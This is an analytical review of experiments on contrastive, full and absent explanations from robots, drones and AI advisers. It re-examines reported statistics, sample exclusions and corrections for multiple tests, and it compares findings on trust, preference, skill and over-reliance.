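| Ingredients | The robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard | 5 reasons, 36 words | 1 reason, 10 words |
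| Hand-mixing | The robot has no mixer and mixes by hand | 3 reasons, 22 words | 1 reason, 10 words |
| Flipping | The robot flips a half-cooked pancake with a spatula | 4 reasons, 26 words | 1 reason, 8 words |
| Charging | A drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station | 4 reasons, 31 words | 1 reason, 16 words |
| Delivery | A drone hands supplies to a rescuer | 7 reasons, 53 words | 3 reasons, 30 words |
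| Depot | A drone flies to the depot to collect supplies | 7 reasons, 53 words | 2 reasons, 17 words |

None of these actions was meant to be a mistake, and Winikoff describes the system as trustworthy. So when he calls an explanation effective, he means that people reported more trust in a system he assumed deserved it.

The charging scenario is also debatable. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer and then flew off to charge. A participant who thought this was wrong may have disagreed with the drone's priorities rather than misjudged its reliability.

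### Nine hypotheses

Winikoff tested nine predictions:

| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | People prefer contrastive explanations to full ones | True in two scenarios, the reverse in two, no significant preference in two |
| H2 | They rate the quality of contrastive explanations higher | No significant difference in any scenario |
| H3 | They more often find the detail in contrastive explanations "about right" | No significant difference in any scenario |
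| H4 | Contrastive explanations lead to more trust than full ones | Supported for both systems |
| H5 | They make people feel that they understand the system better | Supported for hand-mixing only |
| H6 | They make people more confident that the system did the right thing | Supported for ingredients and hand-mixing |
| H7 | Either kind of explanation leads to more trust than none | Not supported |
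| H8 | Either kind makes people more confident than none that the system did the right thing | Not supported, and full explanations made them *less* confident in flipping and charging |
| H9 | Trust in each system has a moderate correlation with trust in technology generally | Supported: 0.52 for the robot, 0.38 for the drone |

The correlations in H9 mean that general trust in technology accounts for about 27% of the variation in people's ranks for trust in the robot, and about 14% for the drone. Winikoff and Sidorenko had also found that general trust influences trust in a particular system without determining it.

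### Strong preferences, but no difference in ratings

People preferred the contrastive explanation for ingredients and hand-mixing, and the full explanation for flipping and charging. In all four cases the median answer was "somewhat prefer" and the preference was statistically significant (the largest *p*-value was .0036). For delivery, people leaned slightly towards the contrastive explanation, but not significantly. For depot, the answers clustered on both sides, so people disagreed rather than being indifferent.

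The full explanation always came first in these questions. A habit of choosing the first option would have favoured full explanations in all six scenarios, so it can't explain why people preferred the contrastive ones for ingredients and hand-mixing. It could have exaggerated the preference for full explanations for flipping and charging, or hidden a preference for the contrastive one for delivery. Familiarity is less of a worry, because almost equal numbers of people had already seen each version.

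None of the six comparisons of quality ratings found a significant difference. The smallest *p*-value was .15, and for flipping it was 1.0, even though people who saw both explanations clearly preferred the full one. This resembles Hsee's result with dictionaries, since someone who reads only one explanation can't tell what it leaves out. But with about 35 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

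The test for H3 doesn't quite match the prediction. Winikoff used a Mann-Whitney test instead of comparing the shares of people who said "about right". In a Mann-Whitney test, answers of "too little" and "too much" can cancel out.

### More trust than full explanations, but hardly more than none

These are the median ratings on the six trust statements:

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
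| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two values because Winikoff reports the full-explanation medians inconsistently. They are 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone when he compares them with the contrastive medians, but these values are swapped when he compares them with the medians for no explanation. The version in the conference proceedings still has this error. The order of the groups is the same either way.

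The difference between contrastive and full explanations was significant for both the robot (*p* = .009) and the drone (*p* = .042). It was about half a point, equivalent to answering one step higher on three of the six statements.

We can also roughly estimate the size of the effect from the *p*-values if we know how many people were in each group. The paper doesn't list the group sizes, but we can work them out from some of its averages. An average of 2.852941 in the contrastive group is 97 divided by 34, and an average of 2.342857 in the full group is 82 divided by 35, so those groups had 34 and 35 people. That leaves 35 people who got no explanation.

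With those numbers, if we pair people who read the contrastive explanation with people who read the full one, the contrastive reader trusted the robot more in about 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. For the drone, the figure is about 64%. Both would be 50% if the type of explanation had made no difference. The plausible ranges are wide, at roughly 55% to 82% for the robot and 50% to 78% for the drone.

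For both systems, median trust among people who got no explanation fell between the medians of the other two groups. It was only about a sixth of a point higher with contrastive explanations than with none, which equals one step on one statement. The gap between contrastive and full explanations may therefore be mostly due to full explanations lowering trust. But this remains uncertain, because neither explanation group differed significantly from the group without one.

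Another problem with the drone result is that the full explanation gets the drone's task wrong in the delivery and depot scenarios. It mentions a task to guide the rescuer, but the drone's task was to deliver supplies. People in the full group read this mistake twice and soon afterwards rated their trust in the drone. Some may have trusted it less because it seemed to have the wrong task. The contrastive explanations avoid the mistake because they don't mention the task. The robot's explanations don't have this problem, so the robot result is the better evidence.

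Winikoff concludes that preference and effectiveness can differ, since contrastive explanations led to more trust even though people didn't consistently prefer them. He adds that Amitai and colleagues found the same thing, but their result is only loosely similar. In their experiment with simulated cars, 49 people tried explanations that used a video, a bar chart or both. They identified a car's priorities correctly 63% of the time with both, 48% with the chart alone and 40% with the video alone. Yet 26 of them ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the video first.

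In the study by Amitai and colleagues, people disliked the explanation that helped them most. But that explanation gave the most information, whereas Winikoff's result favours the explanation with less information. Amitai and colleagues also measured correct answers rather than trust.

### Did the robot do the right thing?

For ingredients and hand-mixing, people were more confident that the robot had done what it should after a contrastive explanation than after a full one. Winikoff reports only averages and *p*-values, but these are precise enough to work out how many people said yes:

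| | Said yes after a contrastive explanation | Said yes after a full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | 30 of 34 (88%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Hand-mixing | 30 of 34 (88%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |

This reconstruction assumes that "yes" scored 3 and the other two answers scored 1 and 2, and that the study used the usual version of the Mann-Whitney test. Under these assumptions, only one set of answers produces both the published averages and *p*-values.

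Oddly, 14 of 35 people wouldn't say that a robot making pancakes was right to take the ingredients out of the cupboard. They were probably reacting to the explanation rather than the action. Three of its five reasons are almost the same: the robot hasn't collected the ingredients, hasn't collected everything it needs, and wants to collect everything it needs. This repetition might well make a reader wonder whether the robot is working properly.

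The evidence on understanding is weaker. Hand-mixing was the only case in which people who read contrastive explanations were significantly more likely to say they understood the decision (*p* = .041), and the survey did not test whether they actually did.

### When no explanation did better

People who got no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read a full one, but only for flipping (*p* = .010) and charging (*p* = .012). Confidence did not differ significantly between people who read a contrastive explanation and people who got none.

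Winikoff found no significant differences in trust, so his results don't support the claim in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. Davies and Esfandiari more accurately describe the effect of full explanations as a loss of confidence, and take it as a warning against wordy explanations.

The group without an explanation skipped the 54 questions about explanations, but this probably doesn't fully explain its higher confidence, since the contrastive group answered them and was not significantly less confident than the group without an explanation. However, the questions could have lowered confidence more in the full group, because a long list of reasons gives a critical reader more to object to.

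### The 57 people left out

Winikoff left out 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, for example by agreeing that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese, which left 131. He then removed 27 of those, about one in five, because their answers to the single trust question and the six trust statements were too far apart. He converted both to a scale of 10 and set the limit at a difference of 2. He does not say whether he chose that limit before looking at the data.

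The filter could remove people whose answers make sense. Suppose Anna agrees that she trusts the robot (6 out of 7) but gives the six statements an average of 3 out of 5, because she doesn't think it will be correct *all the time*. Trusting a machine without thinking it infallible is close to what researchers mean by appropriate trust, but the filter would remove her because her converted scores differ by more than 2. They are 8.6 and 6.0 if the conversion just multiplies each score to put it out of 10, or 8.3 and 5.0 if it also sets the lowest possible answer to zero.

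People answered both attention checks and all the trust questions after reading the explanations, so the exclusions may have caused post-treatment bias, even though the final groups are almost equal in size. Winikoff could easily check this by repeating the trust analysis with everyone, because the survey stopped people who had failed both attention checks only after they had answered the trust questions for both systems. If the advantage of contrastive explanations remained, the exclusions would no longer matter much.

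### Which results survive a correction

Winikoff corrected for multiple tests only when he compared the explanation groups with the group that got none, and only within each scenario. Applying Holm's correction to the published *p*-values gives the following:

| Tests corrected together | Number of tests | Smallest *p*-value | Strictest threshold | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 6 | .000009 | .0083 | 4 |
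| Trust, contrastive and full | 2 | .0086 | .025 | 2 |
| Perceived understanding, contrastive and full | 6 | .041 | .0083 | 0 |
| Confidence that the system was right, contrastive and full | 6 | .0054 | .0083 | 1 (ingredients) |
| Trust, understanding and confidence together | 14 | .0054 | .0036 | 0 |
| Confidence that the system was right, full and none | 6 | .0105 | .0083 | 0 |

The four preference results hold however we group the tests into families, but the trust results depend on the grouping. They hold if trust was the main outcome from the start, which is reasonable for a study about trust, but not if it was one of three outcomes that could each have counted as a success. A plan published in advance would have settled which family to use.

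Correcting all 14 tests together is strict, because the same people answered every question and their answers are probably related. The six *p*-values for confidence (.005, .040, .069, .079, .079 and .95) also look more promising together than one by one, since five are below .08. If those five differences all favour contrastive explanations, a single test on each person's average over the six scenarios might give a clear result, but Winikoff gives the direction only for ingredients and hand-mixing.

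The finding that full explanations can be worse than none is the least secure. Its *p*-values already include a correction for the three pairs of groups, but correcting for the six scenarios as well raises the smaller one to .063, just above the usual .05 threshold. The finding deserves another test, but it is too weak to justify advising designers to remove explanations.

### Too long, or about the wrong alternative?

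Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce trust and confidence. The repetitive explanation in the ingredients scenario fits this idea, but other results don't. The longest explanations, at 53 words each, were for delivery and depot, where he found no significant loss of confidence compared with no explanation. He did find a significant loss for flipping and charging, where the full explanations had only 26 and 31 words. People who read full explanations were also not significantly more likely to complain of too much detail.

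He also mentions an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues, in which people were less likely to follow a system's recommendation when it came with an explanation. The researchers suspected that the explanations told people things they already knew. This could also apply to flipping the pancake, because everyone had just read that one side was ready and that the robot had a spatula.

In the charging scenario, the problem may have been the explanation's content rather than its length. The full explanation includes the reason that the drone had not received any new requests. Readers knew it had already accepted a request to guide a rescuer, so they may have thought the drone had forgotten. A shorter text with the same sentence would have left the same impression. This interpretation may read too much into two results that are not significant after correction, since the scenarios may differ only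 by chance.

Winikoff attributes the mixed preferences to foils that people did not expect. When explaining the flip, the software compared using the spatula with throwing the pancake into the air. Both require the pancake to be ready, so the software removed that reason and left only "I have a spatula". That doesn't help a reader who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake *now* instead of letting it cook.

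He applies this idea only to flipping, but it fits charging at least as well. The contrastive explanation for charging is that the drone flew towards the charging station instead of charging because it wasn't at the station. Few people would ask about that. They are more likely to wonder why it didn't go and guide the rescuer, and only the full explanation gives the reason, which is the low battery. For hand-mixing, though, the obvious alternative is to use a mixer, and the contrastive explanation does address that.

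Being short can't be enough to put people off an explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko had suggested another account, that explanations with a single reason are too short, but people preferred the contrastive explanations for ingredients and hand-mixing, which also had only one reason. Shortness may matter when the one remaining reason isn't the one people wanted.

### A study that could tell these explanations apart

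A repeat study could change the length and the foil separately by using five groups. For the charging scenario, they would read:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Full | All four reasons, with errors corrected |
| Full but condensed | The same facts in about half as many words |
| Contrastive, original foil | "I headed for the station instead of charging because I was not there yet." |
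| Contrastive, expected foil | "I headed for the station instead of guiding the rescuer because my battery was low." |

The two contrastive texts each give one reason and are nearly the same length, so a difference between them would come from the foil. If unexpected foils caused the mixed preferences, people should prefer the expected-foil version to the full explanation, but should not prefer the original-foil version to the full explanation. A pilot study should check which alternative people have in mind in each scenario.

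The condensed version tests the effect of length by giving the same information in fewer words. The 36-word explanation of the ingredients scenario could become "I did this because I need the ingredients to make pancakes, and they are at home", which has 16 words. If length is what lowers people's confidence, confidence should be higher with the condensed version than with the full one. If confidence is lower with both versions than with no explanation, the reasons themselves are the more likely cause.

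Each scenario also needs a version in which the system acts wrongly. The robot could flip a pancake too early because a faulty sensor indicates that the first side is ready. The drone could leave a rescuer waiting because it misreads a full battery as empty.

The difference in trust in the robot was about 0.68 standard deviations, but small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. To detect an effect half that size, a new study with three main comparisons (the two foils, the two lengths, and full against none) would need about 180 people per group, or 900 in total. The rest of the design could follow the model plan in the previous section.

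## What other experiments found when they compared contrastive, full and no explanations

Winikoff's participants reported more trust after contrastive explanations than after full ones. Other researchers have compared similar pairs of explanations and found an advantage for one, the other or neither. Many of these results are compatible because the experiments measured different outcomes or used "contrastive" for different kinds of text.

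### The same information in two forms

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave people two explanations that contained the same information. Participants had to predict how a player called Bob would move through a maze. Both explanations were decision trees, which are charts of true-or-false questions that lead to an action. Every branch of the complete tree ended in a move such as "up", while some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Alice was another player, whose rule participants had just memorised: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something is in the way.

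Suppose Bob moves like Alice except near the right-hand edge, where he always goes left. The contrastive tree has only one question (is Bob near the edge?), while the complete tree must also include Alice's rule. But anyone who reaches "same as Alice" in the contrastive tree must then work out what Alice would do.

The researchers kept data from 51 people, who each made four predictions with each kind of tree in view. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large trees had nine or ten.

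| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Which was faster | Which people rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

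Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complete explanations are generally more effective when they are no larger than contrastive ones. They use "effective" to mean that people answered faster or found the question easier. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

They also say that complete explanations are no worse when they are larger, but the evidence is weak. In the last row, the published test result implies that six people were right only with the contrastive tree and two only with the complete one. These numbers are too small to show that the two trees work equally well, and the contrastive tree's advantage could easily be due to chance.

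The extra step of applying Alice's rule probably explains much of the disadvantage. Forgetting the rule can't explain much of it, since 98% of participants remembered the rule when the researchers checked. People who struggle with decision trees might have found the extra step even harder, but the sample contains few of them because the researchers excluded 36 of the original 87 people for failing practice questions.

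This result is compatible with Winikoff's. His contrastive explanations leave out reasons, so the reader has nothing to reconstruct. The trees also show what Bob will do without giving a reason. The maze experiment suggests that comparing an action with something else isn't helpful in itself, and that a contrastive explanation has to save the reader enough work to make up for the comparison.

### Guessing what the person would have chosen

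Comparing Bob with Alice helps only people who know Alice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried to use a foil that readers already had in mind. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for each fictional person. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI suggests pilates.

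The full explanation is that pilates suits Natalie's fitness level, serves both her goals, and takes place indoors and in groups. The contrastive explanation first mentions that many people would choose resistance training. It then recommends pilates because, although resistance training may build muscle better, pilates does more for flexibility.

The software uses two models to produce the contrastive version. The first scores each exercise roughly as an expert would, multiplying how well it fits the person on each feature by that feature's importance. The second predicts what people without expertise would choose, and the researchers fitted it to 100 choices that 20 people had made without AI. The foil is the exercise the second model ranks highest, excluding the one the AI suggests.

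The software then compares fact and foil on each feature, using the expert's weights:

difference = weight × fit of the fact − weight × fit of the foil

With invented scores for Natalie, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Pilates (fact) | Resistance training (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
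| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation gives positive differences as reasons for the AI's choice and negative ones as concessions, and leaves out features that don't differ. A language model turns the result into sentences.

A contrastive explanation based on a wrong guess at the foil can leave out the reason the reader needed. For example, someone who was thinking of boxing and didn't realise it is too strenuous for Natalie learns nothing about intensity from a comparison with resistance training.

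The model of human choices was only moderately accurate. In tests on pairs of exercises, it correctly predicted a person's preference 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also disagreed about many of the fictional characters, so one foil can't suit everybody. The researchers suggest fitting a model to each user instead.

A program can also use its own second-best option as the foil, but that may be something no human would consider. Or it can let the user name the foil, as in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), by Krarup and colleagues. The user picks an action that is missing from a plan, and the program makes a new plan that includes it and shows the two side by side with their costs. The median extra wait was under four seconds for each planning problem tested. In the evaluation with users, the researchers mainly observed how people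 worked with the system. This shows that the approach is practical, but not that it beats a full explanation.

### Better skill, but the same over-reliance

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues randomly allocated people to five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 in their group's condition, then five more alone to measure whether they had become better at choosing exercises themselves. The AI was right in ten of the 14. The analysis covered 628 people, and the degrees of freedom in the published tests imply the group sizes below.

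| Group | People | Correct afterwards, without AI | Correct during the 14 tasks | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 125 | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 146 | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Contrastive, the person's own first answer as foil | 132 | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| Full explanation | 138 | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| No AI | 87 | 32% | 31% | n/a |

People who read contrastive explanations with a predicted foil learned more than people who read full explanations (*p* = .02 after Holm's correction). The gap was eight percentage points, which is 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The test came straight after the other tasks, so it didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

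Length is unlikely to explain the gain, because both explanations in the published example about Natalie have about 70 words. But readers of the contrastive text also learn something about a second exercise, and that alone might help them on a later test. The random-foil group is a good control for this, because its explanations also discussed two exercises. That group did only slightly better than the full-explanation group, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing a foil that people find tempting. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the difference between predicted and random foils was not significant after correction (*p* = .09).

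Asking people for their own answer first provides a perfect foil. People who were asked learned about as much as those given predicted foils, or slightly less. This may be because those who already agreed with the AI got a full explanation, as there was nothing to contrast, so the group saw fewer contrastive explanations. People in this group also felt less competent, less free to make their own choices and less connected to the AI, perhaps because it is unpleasant to have software explain why your answer is worse than its own.

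None of the explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with AI advice answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Over-reliance was 58% both with full explanations and with contrastive explanations that used a predicted foil. A modest difference in either direction is still plausible, from 0.22 standard deviations in favour of contrastive explanations to 0.27 in favour of full ones.

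The experiment also gave contrastive explanations little chance to reduce over-reliance. The AI's wrong suggestions were common mistakes, which some people would have made anyway. And when the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too. If pilates was the right answer but the AI suggested resistance training, the explanation might compare resistance training with aerobics. Even if that comparison was accurate, it wouldn't show the reader the reasons to choose pilates.

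Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues describe a fact-checking experiment in which a language model presented evidence both for and against a claim, and this did reduce reliance on its wrong verdicts. That experiment differed from the exercise experiment in two important ways. A claim is either true or false, so whenever the verdict was wrong, the alternative was right. The text also argued for the alternative, whereas the exercise explanations only conceded a few advantages before arguing against it. Both kinds of text can be called "contrastive", but the fact-checking text helps the reader challenge the AI, while the exercise explanations mostly defend the AI's choice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues also cite the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that showing an AI's top two answers can reduce over-reliance in some situations.

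The researchers also examined whether contrastive explanations help some groups less than others. After contrastive explanations with predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right on the final test, and people who scored low got 42%. This suggests that the explanations may not help everyone equally, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

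### Trust, satisfaction and usefulness

The exercise experiment had no separate trust score, but its questions about feeling connected to the AI included trust. Scores on these questions averaged about 3.4 out of 5 after both full explanations and contrastive ones with a predicted foil. People who felt more connected to the AI also followed more of its wrong advice (*r* = .22), although they were more accurate overall (*r* = .26). How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned (*r* = .01).

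In a bachelor's thesis, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, Wu (2024) tested a contrast that lengthened the explanation. Forty students supervised a simulated robot rescuing people from burning offices. They all saw a chart of how much each factor mattered to the robot's assessment of the situation. Half also saw what would have had to differ for the robot to make the opposite decision, so this addition is closer to a counterfactual explanation.

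| | Chart only | Chart and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's abilities (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the robot's morals (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.39 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.59 |
| Share of the robot's decisions that people overrode | 6% | 1.6% |

Wu reports a significant rise in trust in the robot's abilities (*p* = .029). But the published figures match a test for two ratings by the same person, and these ratings came from separate groups. An ordinary comparison of the two averages gives a *p*-value of about .06. Wu tested only whether satisfaction had risen, which is why the thesis gives *p* = .97 for it. A test for a change in either direction gives a *p*-value of about .06 for the fall in satisfaction.

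People may have trusted the robot more while liking its explanations less, but the evidence for both is weak because each group had 20 people. They also overrode the robot less often, but the difference was not significant.

People may also rate an explanation as useful when it doesn't help them. In *ACTER* (2024), participants watched a simulated car crash on a motorway. One group then saw explanations that identified alternative actions the car could have taken earlier, and another saw explanations without these alternatives. The first group rated its explanations as more useful, more detailed and easier to act on, but was not significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong or correcting it. If we apply Holm's correction to the three ratings, only the difference in detail remains significant, so the advantage in perceived usefulness is also uncertain.

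People sometimes prefer the longer of two explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations of a program's behaviour and asked which helped them understand it most. Some explanations compared the program's choice only with its second-best option, and others listed all the consequences. People preferred explanations with ample information, and ones that covered the program's whole strategy rather than its next action. Using the second-best option as the comparison may have contributed to this, since it needn't be the alternative that people were wondering about.

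In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested several types of explanation for self-driving cars with 101 people and found that the type mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. They also concluded that explanations that name causes, especially contrastive ones, can improve accountability, meaning that they help people assess what the car did. It is natural to ask after a crash why the car braked rather than swerved, but few people need to know why a pancake robot opened a cupboard. Routine scenarios like Winikoff's may therefore understate how much the type of explanation matters.

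*Why Not Explain?*, by Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, also reports on 101 people. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes one study of that size, so the participants are probably the same and the findings are best counted as a single result.

### What "no explanation" means

The exercise experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the recommendations, because the group without AI got neither. People in that group chose exercises on their own and scored 31% during the tasks. Every group with AI did far better, but the recommendations alone could account for the entire difference. To find out what the explanations added, the experiment would have needed a group that saw only a recommendation, such as "the AI suggests pilates".

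The exclusions make the comparison even less certain. The researchers recruited 800 people, and if the software allocated them evenly, the exclusions removed almost half of the group without AI but only 9% to 22% of each group with AI. One rule, which removed people who answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly, applied only to the groups with AI. That would raise those groups' averages, but removing careless people from the group without AI could raise its average too, and we can't tell which effect was larger.

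With those reservations, people learned little or nothing from full explanations. Those who read them got 39% right on the final test, compared with 32% for people who never had AI, and the difference was not significant after correction. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, in which recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from.

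Experiments that did include advice without an explanation found mixed effects on reliance. Explanations led people to follow slightly more of the correct advice about used cars, but made no significant difference in Warren's 2026 fact-checking experiment. They made wrong labels on headlines more persuasive in Danry's experiment, and made people less likely to follow a recommendation in Kaptein's.

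The explanations of used-car prices and headlines gave people arguments for a conclusion, while Kaptein's may have contained only what they already knew. People who had assumed that a system had special information might well trust it less after seeing that its reasons were ordinary, though this is only a guess.

### The results by outcome

The table compares contrastive explanations with full ones when an experiment tested both. Wu compared a chart with and without a contrast, and ACTER compared explanations with and without alternative actions.

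| Outcome | Experiment | Result for the contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Winikoff | Preferred in two scenarios, rejected in two, unclear in two |
| Preference | Van der Waa and colleagues | People preferred ample information |
| Perceived quality | Winikoff | No significant difference |
| Perceived quality | Wu | Lower satisfaction, but weak evidence |
| Perceived quality | *ACTER* | More useful and detailed |
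| Perceived difficulty | Narayanan and colleagues | Harder when the complete tree was small |
| Trust | Winikoff | Higher |
| Trust | Wu | Higher for the robot's abilities, but weak evidence |
| Feeling connected to the AI, including trust | Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues | No significant difference with a predicted foil |
| Predicting the system | Narayanan and colleagues | Slower in two of four cases, no significant difference in accuracy |
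| Finding and correcting failures | *ACTER* | No significant difference |
| Accuracy with advice | Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Over-reliance | Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Skill without advice | Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues | Higher with a predicted foil |
| Accountability | Omeiza and colleagues | Better when the explanation names causes |

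### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the results seem to conflict only because the experiments measured different things. Narayanan's participants were slower with contrastive trees, while Winikoff's trusted a robot more after contrastive explanations. An explanation can be harder to use and still make a good impression. Similarly, contrastive explanations can improve people's skill at choosing exercises without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

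Length probably explains some of the remaining differences between the results. In the maze, the contrastive tree was at a disadvantage until it became much smaller than the complete one. Winikoff's contrastive explanations were much shorter than his full ones, and people trusted the robot more after reading them. In the exercise example, the two texts were equally long, and feelings about the AI barely differed. This suggests that brevity, rather than contrast, produced Winikoff's result. But the three experiments differ in many other ways, and Wu's longer contrastive version may have raised trust.

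The choice of foil is the most likely reason the experiments differed on over-reliance. Readers had a much better chance of rejecting a wrong verdict when the text gave reasons for the right alternative than when it compared two wrong exercises. The foil may also explain some of the mixed results on preference, as Winikoff suggested for his own. Of these experiments, only the exercise one varied the foil directly, and the difference it found between predicted and random foils could still be due to chance.

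The effect of giving people any explanation, rather than none, remains the hardest to predict. Explanations made people follow advice more in some experiments and less in Kaptein's. The researchers used different tasks, texts and comparison groups, but differences in measurement can't explain the conflicting results, because following advice is much the same behaviour in each case. Anyone predicting that explanations will increase or reduce reliance therefore needs a reason specific to the task, such as whether the explanation tells people something they didn't know.
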